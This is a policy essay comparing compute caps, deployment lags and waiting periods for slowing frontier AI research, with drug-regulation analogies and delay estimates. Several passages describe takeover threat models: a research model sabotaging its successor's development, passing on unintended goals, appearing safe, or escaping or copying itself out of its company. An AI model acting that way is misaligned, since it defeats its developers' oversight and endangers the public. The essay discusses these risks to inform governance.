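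Auditing is another weak point. Dean and Larsen say the basic method could not withstand determined cheating, such as using outside computers or misclassifying capability work. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%, or 40% more than the rule allows.

It also matters where the freed computing power goes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can give safety research more computing power by taking it from customers or from capability research. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taking it from customers, mostly early on, reduces the chance to 51%. Cutting capability research as well reduces it by at most one more percentage point under the best rule tested. The model limits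 how long a capability can be delayed, so it cannot test the many years of slowdown that Lifland wants. The result still suggests giving less to customers and more to safety research in Dean and Larsen's example, where 32 of the 45 percentage points taken from capability research go to customers and only 7 go to research that does not advance capabilities.

### Caps and deployment lags compared

Romeo Dean compares the cap with a deployment lag in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong under his and Lifland's usernames. A lag sets a minimum age for the models that do AI research. Dean also considers a freeze, which bars models above a fixed capability level from that work.

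He thinks caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, but says he may well change his mind. Politics aside, he would combine them, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has long-term and structural benefits. If one were much more feasible, he would push for that.

A cap stops many experiments on the day it takes effect, whereas a lag makes the company work with an older model, which may be nearly as good as the newest while progress is slow. As progress accelerates, a model of the same age falls further behind the newest one, so the lag holds the company back more.

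Lifland and colleagues point out that a lag also postpones the moment when the AI doing the research is capable of sabotaging it or aligning the next model to itself. A cap doesn't reduce this danger, because the newest model could start work on its successor on its first day, though with less computing power.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a lag and a cap need much the same accounting, because a company could break either rule on chips that nobody is watching. A lag may look easier to police, since an auditor only has to check which model is in use, but that check would miss models run on those chips.

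| Rule | What an auditor must establish |
|---|---|
| Compute cap | How much computing power the company has, and how much of it goes to capability work |
| Deployment lag | That no restricted model does AI research inside the company, and that no such research comes in through publicly released models, including a competitor's |
| Approval before a training run | That no unapproved run is taking place on unreported chips |

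Lifland's article also identifies a problem with gates that delay only training runs. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms while they waited, and the company could use them all at once when approval came, so capabilities might jump. Thieves could also steal the unused methods.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger prefers a gate to a cap. According to Dean, whose comparison is partly a response to him, Hubinger would slow AI by blocking internal deployment instead of reallocating computing power. He mostly has in mind a system where risk assessments determine what a company may use. The point about sabotage is a good argument for his view, because a block on internal deployment keeps an untested model away from its successor, and a cap doesn't.

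Rules can also block internal deployment without depending on anyone's verdict. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor and, for a fixed number of days, use that version only for safety testing. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, for example if the company needed a corrected model to counter one already causing damage. Training could continue throughout, because stopping it would let unused algorithms build up and discourage companies from submitting versions for testing.

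### Making progress conditional on safety

A cap or a fixed lag applies whether or not a particular model looks dangerous. Amodei prefers a conditional rule that blocks models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Lifland quotes this position and disputes it.

In August, the AI Futures Project made a good case for conditional rules. Lifland and colleagues described a cap on the existential risk a company could run, for example 1% a month. Companies would then have a reason to agree on safer methods, even ones ten times less efficient. They could also advance when it was safe, and use the more capable models for safety research. The group called this its best guess at the ideal system, but warned that it needed more preparation and would be vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

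By late November, the project was arguing against the method for now. Westover discusses a system based on safety cases, in which a company argues that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns.

Westover first supposes that auditors can always tell whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. He would still object to using their judgment as the only brake. A company close to building a dangerous model already has methods that someone could steal, even if it deploys nothing. Stopping at the last moment is like braking at the edge of a cliff, because the brakes may work less well than the driver expects. It also leaves governments little time to reach a deal, and a promise to stop later is harder to believe than stopping now. Companies might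 even avoid releasing models or testing them on risky tasks, which would give the public a false sense of security.

Westover says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make controversial judgements under strong pressure to let development continue, and they could favour some companies over others. He expects that companies would carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval". He also concedes that an audit system could instead pause development for too long.

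This is a serious objection to any gate whose reviewers understand little. It applies to the decision at the end of the waiting period, but not to the wait, which needs no judgement. Even these reviewers can still refuse a model after an obvious incident. Westover thinks that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face already show that development at full speed is unsafe, so he would slow every company now instead of judging models one at a time. Lifland still supports a government power to block models, because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks themselves. The project objects to using that power as the main way to set the pace of development.

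Caps also require contested judgements. Someone has to decide whether an experiment counts as capability work, and companies would press for lenient decisions. But this is a narrower judgement than assessing a safety case, because an auditor can inspect what an experiment did, whereas they would have to predict what a model will do. The think tank IFP proposes a mix of caps and gates, in which crossing a risk threshold would trigger incentives to shift resources away from automated AI research. Someone would still have to judge when research had crossed the threshold.

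### Whether a weak brake is worth having

Even if these critics are right about how much delay the world needs, a small delay may still be worth having. Nobody knows how long the safety work will take. Suppose it could take anywhere from 0 to 20 years, with equal probability, and that superintelligence will arrive in two years. The work then has a 10% chance of being finished in time. A gate that adds three months raises that chance to 11.25%, a small gain but worth a lot if the alternative is a catastrophe.

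Whether a delay counts as long also depends on what it is compared with. Lotz quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay can cost one company much of its lead and still do little to make the world safer.

Supporters of short waits also expect them to get longer. Lifland sees Anthropic's 14-day wait as good practice for the technique. Under Amodei's proposed law, an agency could lengthen the wait without a new statute. The plan by annawang would start with a 10-day wait and possibly extend it to 90 days, partly because short tests are less likely to reveal problems in more capable models.

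The more troubling possibility is that a weak rule satisfies the demand for a strong one. Let *r* be the chance of getting a strong rule if no gate exists, and *d* the amount by which a gate reduces that chance. The strong rule would delay dangerous AI by *R* months and the gate by *G* months. If the gate stays in force unless the strong rule replaces it, adopting the gate adds to the expected delay only if

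(1 − *r* + *d*) × *G* > *d* × *R*

With invented values of *r* = 20%, *R* = 60 and *G* = 3, the break-even value of *d* is about 4 percentage points. A gate that cut the chance of a strong rule from 20% to 15% would shorten the expected delay. If it instead raised the chance to 25%, the expected delay would grow from 12 months to more than 17. The gate's effect on later politics could therefore matter more than the three months it adds directly.

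Nobody has measured *d*, and it could be negative. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version of pacing unless someone first develops workable mechanisms. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, is less worried about flawed rules. She thinks regulating AI too little is far worse than regulating it too much, and that badly designed rules will often just slow development by accident.

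A federal law could keep a weak gate from overriding stronger state rules by setting a floor that states may exceed. Amodei wants any federal law to be primarily such a floor, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees. Legislators could still lose interest, though. This seems more likely if the gate issues approvals than if it only imposes a waiting period, because a minister can cite an official approval as evidence that the problem is under control.

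To police even a short wait properly, auditors would have to account for all of a company's computing power, which is most of the work of policing a cap. Larsen and Dean argue that governments could write stronger, more workable rules faster if companies had already built and tested a system for tracking that computing power. A gate that relied on the company's word would not produce such a system.

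## The case against mandatory delay

Other critics object to mandatory delay itself. Some count what people lose while they wait for new models, and others expect approval gates to make AI development more dangerous or less fair.

### Benefits that arrive late

Amodei wants a waiting period but acknowledges that delay could do harm. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He has also called cars, aeroplanes and drugs the best analogy for AI at its current stage. Drugs are the most useful comparison here because economists have spent fifty years trying to measure the harm from slow approval.

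Under a 1938 law, a US company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found grounds to reject it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress made companies wait for approval. Approval required evidence that the drug was safe and well-controlled trials showing that it worked.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published a cost-benefit study of the change. Seidman explains the method in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). If doctors had been buying useless drugs before 1962, demand for a new drug should have dropped as they found out. Peltzman compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later, saw little difference, and concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent. He valued the saving on ineffective drugs at about $100 million a year, against costs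 of $300 million to $400 million from a reduced flow of new drugs and information and $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was comparable to a 5% to 10% tax on all prescriptions, according to a summary quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist.

Companies introduced about 42 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, and only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA replied the decline had begun before the law and that the number of truly important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman had already allowed for the earlier decline, and he considered the FDA's test of importance highly subjective. His argument about safety was weaker because he had to guess how often disasters like thalidomide would happen. He concluded that the law had so far neither made drugs much safer nor held back any extraordinary treatment.

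A 1992 law instead aimed to speed up drug review. Companies began to pay fees to the FDA, and the agency promised to decide most applications within six to ten months. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster review had been worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies. This benefit seemed much larger than the harm from nine drugs that the FDA later withdrew.

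However, they estimated deaths from reports that patients, doctors and companies chose to send in, and most side effects go unreported. For Vioxx, an arthritis drug on sale from 1999 to 2004, the reports implied 1,349 deaths from heart attacks. Epidemiologists studied the records of Californian patients at Kaiser Permanente, a health provider, and their figures imply 38,720 to 61,600 deaths nationwide.

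| Effect | Life-years |
|---|---|
| Gain from faster review, at $100,000 per life-year | 140,000 to 310,000 |
| Loss from all nine withdrawn drugs, using voluntary reports | At most 55,600 |
| Loss from Vioxx alone, using patient records | 627,000 to 998,000 |

On the higher figures, the harm from Vioxx alone cancels the entire gain. But an FDA official dismissed those figures as the product of a mathematical model, and it is unclear whether a slower review would have stopped the drug. If not, that harm is not evidence against faster review. In other cases, faster approval clearly helped. Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The drug evidence doesn't settle whether the benefits of delay outweigh its harms, but it shows that the answer can depend heavily on a single missed fault.

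Supporters of a gate can reply that much of the loss Peltzman estimated came from drugs that companies never developed because approval had become so expensive, whereas a 60-day wait requires no trials. Under Amodei's proposal, customers could also use a new model immediately, so their only loss would come from its successors arriving later.

Those later benefits could still be large. The AI Futures Project expects Amodei's wait to postpone full automation of AI research by about two months. Roughly 60 million people die each year, or 10 million in two months. If cures also arrive two months later, and would have prevented a third of these deaths, the wait causes 3.3 million deaths, about 1 in 2,500 of the people alive today. In expectation, it prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.04 percentage points.

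For anyone who puts that chance at 10%, the wait has to remove only 0.4% of the danger to be worthwhile. Others think there is little danger to remove. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (2026), the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he doesn't "really see the cause for concern". On that view, even a short wait is probably not worthwhile.

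### Progress that builds up during the wait

A capability overhang is a stock of possible improvements that a developer has not yet used, like the unused algorithms that worry Lifland. A gate could create one as follows:

1. The gate stops a company from starting its next training run.
2. During the wait, the company keeps installing chips, and its researchers keep finding more efficient methods.
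3. When approval comes, the company uses all the new chips and methods at once.
4. The resulting model is further ahead of its predecessor than it would have been, so safety measures that worked on the predecessor are less likely to work on it.

Suppose a company's stock of chips and the efficiency of its methods both double every year, so its effective computing power quadruples. If the company starts a training run every six months, each run has twice the effective computing power of the last. If a gate stretches the interval to nine months, each run has 2.8 times as much as the last. The gate holds the company back at first, but the run that starts in month 18 has eight times the original effective computing power either way. With the gate, the company reaches that level in two larger steps instead of three.

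This example assumes that the gate stops training while research continues at full speed. Amodei's wait instead restricts a model's use in research. The next training run can start on schedule, so chips don't pile up, but the researchers have to work with an older model and therefore discover less. Tadepalli's formula gave 68% of the former research speed for half as much labour. At that speed, methods that would have doubled in efficiency over a year would improve by about 60%. The company doesn't make the remaining discoveries during the wait, so it has no stock of them to apply afterwards.

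Research speeds up suddenly when the wait ends and the new model starts work. But the model is no more capable than it was when it finished training, so the jump is no larger than it would have been without a gate. A rule that restricted research directly would leave fewer unused methods, although companies could still accumulate chips.

How much an overhang matters is disputed. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht cited the minimal overhang of computing power as one of the signs that AI development was going well, and so as one of the reasons not to pause it. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that such an overhang matters little compared with the acceleration that will come from taking humans out of research. If that is right, a gate that keeps new models out of research addresses the larger source of sudden progress.

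Leicht answered the criticism with a different worry, that a pause could ruin the finances of an industry that depends on heavy investment. Developers would still know that advanced AI was feasible and would look for other ways to build it, perhaps in secret. The next attempt might then begin in worse conditions, with governments in charge or with less dependence on a supply chain that several countries control. This concern is reasonable for a long halt, but much less persuasive against a wait of 60 to 90 days during which companies can sell every model they have.

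### The gap between internal and public models

The AI Futures Project favours a long slowdown, but it published one of the strongest objections to gates on public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) warns that such gates widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those available to everyone else.

Its main example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic said it withheld because the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic began using the first version internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it four months later. The author, writing in a personal capacity, tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released it soon after training because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

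The argument starts from how an AI takeover might happen. A company uses a model to develop its successor. If the model has goals its makers didn't intend, or serves only a few people, it can pass on those goals or that loyalty. The catastrophe might come later, after the company releases a far more capable descendant. A gate at that release would probably be too late, because the descendant might be able to appear safe, win the political argument over its release, or escape from the company, so the time to intervene is before the earlier model takes over the research.

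A wide gap between unreleased and public models causes other problems. Outsiders can't prepare for abilities they haven't seen, power concentrates in the few companies that have the best models, and safety researchers elsewhere have to study weaker systems. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. They could respond because Anthropic chose to disclose the attack.

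METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives further reasons not to rely on a release gate. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and employees can misuse one in secret. A misaligned model could sabotage research or try to copy itself outside the company. METR still considers testing before release necessary, but also wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and to forecast them before training.

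The best defence of a release gate is that it keeps dangerous tools from criminals. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It says biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but that refusing dangerous biological requests hinders defenders less than refusing cyber requests does. It also concedes that plausibly the biggest drawback of early release is that rivals can use the model for their own research or train on its outputs. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If they are right, it would be reckless to close the gap between internal and public models by releasing everything.

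A gate on internal use is another way to close the gap between a company's access to a model and the public's. If a company may use a model for research from the first day but must wait 120 days to release it, its researchers have the model four months before the public does. If it may release the model immediately but must wait 90 days before using it for capability research, the public has it three months earlier. Users can then find faults before the model helps build its successor. *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends this order for models close to automating AI research.

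Amodei's waiting period allows a company to release a model before using it to develop a successor, but doesn't require it. A company could keep a model to itself for 90 days and then use it to develop its successor without the public knowing. Starting the wait on the day of release, as Dwarkesh Patel suggests, would prevent that. The law would also have to stop rivals from using the released model in their own capability research during the wait, because otherwise it would slow only the developer.

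In Congress, this objection applies more to the MONITOR Act, which requires a licence at public release, than to the SAFE AI Act, which also covers internal deployment.

### Official discretion and the cost to small firms

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would make regulation serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his complaint that risk assessments, audits and the like are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He thinks such rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. On a podcast in March, he objected to companies having to go to Washington for permission to release a model (quoted in MRC Free Speech America, 2026).

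Drug regulation gives this charge some support. Parke-Davis, a drug company, submitted 27 pages to the FDA for a product in 1938 and more than 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968. Paperwork on that scale is a much heavier burden for a company with one product than for one with fifty.

Suppose an AI law costs every developer $10 million a year in audits and assessments. That is 0.025% of revenue for a company with revenue of $40 billion, and half of revenue for one with $20 million. A 90-day gate before public release widens this difference. The large company goes on selling its previous model, but a start-up with a single model and costs of $4 million a month spends $12 million while it waits to make its first sale.

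A 90-day wait before research use has nearly the opposite effect. Both companies can sell their models immediately, but the leading developer has to wait before using its best model to extend its lead, while a start-up without a frontier model loses nothing. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against the audits and approvals in Amodei's plan than against its speed limit.

Thresholds can also protect small firms. California's SB 53 requires risk assessments only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only for models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued for simple rules with such thresholds in an earlier dispute with Sacks. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies down. But thresholds can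 miss a dangerous model built by a small developer, and safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

Some supporters of regulation also distrust Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants governments to rein in the race but objects to letting the company that is winning it decide how. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he wrote in September. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the call for pacing may be sincere but thinks extra time would also suit the frontier companies' strategy. These are good reasons for Congress to get advice from people without a stake in Anthropic. They don't show that a waiting period is a bad rule, since a company can benefit from a rule that also protects everyone else.

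*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of approval. Courts would make companies pay for harm their products caused, and no official would have to predict that harm. But liability does little about an internal model that has not harmed anyone. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that liability could widen the gap between internal and released models, by making companies more cautious about release but not about research.

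Official discretion is a problem even if no company captures the regulator. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Staff members told Seidman that one person who could block approvals distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs. Officials also had reason to be cautious. An FDA commissioner said he could find no congressional hearing that had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings on approvals were too frequent to count.

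The FDA's managers eventually recognised the problem and began to remove the bottlenecks. A law can limit the damage sooner by setting a review deadline and requiring reviewers to give reasons, though deadlines can produce hasty approvals. These limits matter most when reviewers understand little, because neither they nor anyone else can easily show that a refusal was mistaken.

Leicht likes the idea of going faster when security and resilience are adequate and slower when they aren't, but he says no one knows how to put it into practice. He thinks a pause that passed Congress would probably bind only the United States, which could then lose its lead to China, and would not limit internal deployment. He would start with transparency rules, then add outside audits, and then narrow interventions for whatever danger remained.

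*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* asks what happens if an audit finds a system too dangerous. The question is fair because an audit protects people only if someone can act on it. An approval gate that can block the system is one possible answer, and it could fit into Leicht's last step. His criticism is stronger against a vague promise to slow down than against a 60-day wait, whose length is at least easy to define.

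### False reassurance

A reviewer who understands little will still sign an approval, and the public may take the signature to mean that the model is safe. Westover objected to a "stamp of approval" because companies could continue to act dangerously behind it. Approval could also make users less careful. A hospital might give an approved model access to patient records it would otherwise have kept separate, and a bank might stop checking the model's work.

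Let *s* be the share of the expected harm that the delay removes, and *k* the proportion by which misplaced trust increases what remains. The gate reduces harm overall only if

(1 − *s*)(1 + *k*) < 1, or equivalently *k* < *s* / (1 − *s*)

If the delay removes 10% of the harm, users' trust in the approval cancels the gain if it raises the remaining harm by about 11%. Suppose the precautions of hospitals, banks and other users currently prevent half of the harm a model could do, so that harm would double if everyone dropped them. If risk is spread evenly among users, the gate increases total harm if more than about 11% of them drop their precautions because of the approval. If the delay removes half of the harm, the gain would be cancelled only if every user dropped their precautions.

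Nobody has measured *k* for AI. It would be small if few people knew about the approval, or if users kept checking a model's work anyway. It would also matter little for dangers that users can't reduce, such as a model sabotaging research inside the company that made it. The risk of false reassurance is therefore greatest for a gate on public release, where harm is limited by the caution of the people who rely on the approval.

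A release gate can also mislead people about unreleased models. METR warns against treating a model as completely safe just because its developer hasn't deployed it. That mistake is easy to make if the law requires approval only at release.

A pure waiting period largely avoids the problem, since nobody signs anything when it expires. Where a law requires approval, the approval notice could be worded more modestly. It could state that the model had waited 60 days, list the tests and incidents the reviewer considered, and add that the reviewer had not established that the model was safe. Legislators could also keep developers fully liable for approved models, which would give companies a reason to continue their own checks after approval.

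## How much time a gate adds

A 60-day wait delays the next model by less than 60 days, because the company continues its research with the model it has already cleared. It loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given it, which may be a lot or very little.

### The loss from one wait

Suppose each model makes research *g* times as fast as its predecessor did. During a wait of *w* days, the company uses the old model to do work that would have taken *w*/*g* days with the new one. The wait therefore delays the next model by

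*w* − *w*/*g* = *w*(1 − 1/*g*)

If *g* is 2 and the wait is 60 days, the company does 30 days' worth of work in 60 days and loses 30. Over four generations of models, it loses 120 days. If *g* is 1.2, the old model is nearly as useful as the new one, and the company loses 10 days per wait.

| Wait | *g* = 1.2 | *g* = 1.5 | *g* = 2 | *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 5 days | 7 days | 11 days |
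| 60 days | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 30 days | 45 days | 68 days |

The formula assumes that research speed determines when the next model is ready, which isn't always true. Pretraining can occupy a company's chips for months, and a better research assistant does little to shorten a run that has already begun. If the company started its next run before the wait began, the wait would delay the resulting model by less than the formula predicts.

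The time a gate adds also depends on when the clock starts. In the proposal for a fixed period of safety testing, annawang lists three possibilities: the first checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training), the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the version the company eventually uses. If a company can file a similar enough checkpoint 40 days before training ends, a 60-day wait delays the finished model by only 20 days. With *g* = 2, the loss then falls from 30 days to 10.

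The delay also grows when the same speedup comes in smaller steps. A company might double its research speed through two improvements, each making research 1.41 times as fast. If each has to wait 60 days, the company loses about 35 days, instead of the 30 it would lose with a single doubling. With ever smaller steps, the loss approaches 60 × ln 2, or about 42 days. If every small improvement has to wait, the total delay is at most about *w* × ln *S*, where *w* is the wait for each improvement and *S* is the overall increase in research speed.

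A company could also avoid the wait altogether by taking small steps. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", and each small improvement might be too minor to count as significant compared with the model just before it. The plan by annawang compares each new version with the last model to complete its wait, so the second small improvement would count as a doubling.

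### When models queue behind the gate

The formula holds only while developing a model takes longer than the wait. If research keeps accelerating, a company could finish its next model before the previous one clears the gate.

In an example with invented numbers, a company needs 120 days to develop model 1 with its existing tools. Every model takes the same amount of work to develop, and each one doubles the speed of research. Without a gate, the company uses each model immediately to develop the next, so the models take 120 days, 60 days, 30 days, 15 days and so on. At that rate, the company could develop any number of models in less than 240 days. No real company could achieve this runaway growth, because the need for chips and experiments would hold it back.

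| Model | Finished with no gate | Finished with a 14-day wait | Finished with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 120 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| 2 | Day 180 | Day 187 | Day 210 |
| 3 | Day 210 | Day 224 | Day 270 |
| 4 | Day 225 | Day 246 | Day 300 |
| 5 | Day 233 | Day 261 | Day 330 |
| 6 | Day 236 | Day 268 | Day 345 |
| 7 | Day 238 | Day 275 | Day 360 |

With the 60-day wait, models 2 and 3 each lose 30 days, as the formula predicts. The company finishes model 3 on the day it may start using model 2, and after that it finishes new models before earlier ones clear the gate. When model 3 clears on day 330, models 4 and 5 are already in the queue. The delay then grows by only about 15 days per model, because the company uses the same older model to help develop several new ones.

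The total delay keeps growing, though, and the runaway does not occur. Research speed on any day depends on a model at least 60 days old, so it can become very high but not infinite. By day 390, six models are waiting and the company is finishing a new one every few days.

In this example, any number of models can wait for approval at the same time. A reviewer who could consider only one at a time would slow the company a little more, to nine models by day 390 instead of eleven. But the company would submit only its best model each time. After model 3 the reviewer would see model 5, and then model 9, so each decision would cover a bigger jump than the last.

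### Published estimates of the delay

Two groups have simulated waiting periods, both using the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. Their agreement is weak evidence, because any error in that model would affect both results. Lifland gives the project's own figures for two milestones: an AI as good at AI research as the best humans, which would fully automate that research, and an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock estimate the delay to superintelligence.

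| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 5 months | No estimate |

The delays differ mainly because they are measured at different milestones. A 60-day wait adds about one day of delay per day of waiting by the time AI research is fully automated, and about two by the time of superintelligence. The ratio rises because more models have passed through the gate by then, and each has brought a larger gain in research speed.

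A short wait adds more delay per day of waiting than a long one. According to Gould and Bostock's figures, each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days, compared with 2.1 for a 60-day wait. Queueing is a likely reason. In the invented example, the two waits delay model 7 by 37 and 122 days. These totals are so close to the published ones only by luck, but the reason the longer wait adds less delay per day probably applies to both. Once the company is finishing models faster than they clear the gate, each extra day of waiting delays it less.

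Gould and Bostock compare their result with Amodei's hope that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year. Larsen and Dean estimate that their compute cap would delay succession by a year.

Even the project's own estimates assume a generous version of the rule. Lifland assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's version would exempt modest ones. The estimates are also medians of wide distributions, so the actual delay could be much longer or shorter.

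The starting date is probably the weaker assumption. Even a law passed in January 2027 would take effect in July 2028 if it had the same 18-month delay as most of the SAFE AI Act. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) gives July 2027 as the AI Futures Project's median forecast for AI that dominates top human experts. If that forecast is right, the law would take effect a year too late to affect either of the project's milestones. Companies could adopt the wait voluntarily before then, as Anthropic has done with its 14-day wait.

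### Why a six-week training delay gains only days

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining by six weeks will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. That is a small delay from a decision that looks like a bigger sacrifice than a 14-day wait.

One reason is that the postponement happens once, whereas the project's estimate for the 14-day wait assumes the company repeats the wait throughout takeoff. The other is that research continues during the six weeks, so the run starts later but uses better methods, which recovers most of the lost time.

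If the project is right, the company loses about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, which corresponds to a *g* between 1.05 and 1.08 in the formula. The length of a training delay is therefore a poor measure of how much it slows AI. This delay could still be worthwhile, since its main purpose was security and alignment.

### Long lags and growing computing power

Lifland wants a longer wait, and Gan calculates what a very long one might do. Under the rule he calls an R&D-model lag, capability research may use only the model of *ℓ* months earlier. He measures capability *F* on a scale from 0, for AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for AI that dominates top human experts. In the scenario, capability rises at a rate proportional to

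10^*F*(*t* − *ℓ*) × √(research compute)

The first factor represents help from AI. A model at the top of the scale makes research ten times as fast as a model at the bottom does. The second factor represents experiments. It doubles research speed every year because computing power doubles every six months. Without a lag, the climb from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, a figure Gan draws from the AI Futures Project's judgements.

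A lag of 21 months delays the most affected milestone by 12 months, or a little over half a month for each month of lag. This is far less than in Gould and Bostock's simulation. Gan chose the 21-month lag because a foreign rival would need roughly a year to catch up if the leading US companies stopped.

Much of the difference comes from the length of the lag. Gan doesn't report a two-month lag, but putting one into the equations delays the final milestone by about 2.6 months, or 1.3 months per month of lag. A short lag causes most of its delay near the end. At full speed, the company covers the upper half of the capability scale in the last three months, when a model only two months old is far behind.

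In the same equations, a longer lag brings diminishing returns because delaying or banning better assistants doesn't slow the progress that comes from more chips. Suppose a law permanently banned using any model better than the one at the bottom of the scale for AI research. The company would still reach the top after about 30 months, 12 months late, because its computing power would have grown 32-fold.

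That conclusion depends on Gan's assumption that computing power keeps growing at the same rate under any rule. The assumption is reasonable for a short wait. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its total for all of 2023 was $433 million. But a company that couldn't use its best models for research for 21 months might buy fewer chips. Gan presents the scenario as an illustration, not as an estimate of what a real lag would do.

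### METR's estimate of AI's contribution

All of these delays depend on how much AI speeds up research. If better models barely help, a company loses almost nothing by using an older one.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and staff surveys. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team also interviewed about 15 employees. The team found a doubling in Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks and tentatively estimated that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

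The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Many of the tasks have clear answers, so the results may not apply to messier work. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

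The findings still surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The unreleased models show that progress has accelerated beyond the one jump when Claude Mythos appeared, although Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that it had not.

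A doubling in the pace of progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the company's methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
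2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the increase in labour must be the square of the increase in results, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so sustaining the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra suggests that the necessary increase may now be about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain from internal models, which fits the third step surprisingly well. Cotra considers all of these figures very uncertain.

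Her reasoning helps show that the formula should use the speedup in research rather than the gain in researchers' productivity. A company might announce that its new model makes researchers twice as productive as the last one did. Under the square-root rule in the second step, research would speed up by only 1.41 times, and a 60-day wait would add 18 days instead of the 30 you would get by using the productivity figure.

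### The dispute over computing power

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. Tadepalli gives AI less than half the credit because he also counts research compute, the extra chips that a company would buy to test its faster researchers' ideas. If labour and research compute grow in proportion, the exponents in his formula (0.55 and 0.45) give labour 55% of their joint effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

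The argument assumes that Anthropic expanded its research compute in this way. Its rapidly growing spending shows that it could buy enough chips, but not how many went to research. To explain an acceleration, research compute would also have to have grown faster after October 2025 than before.

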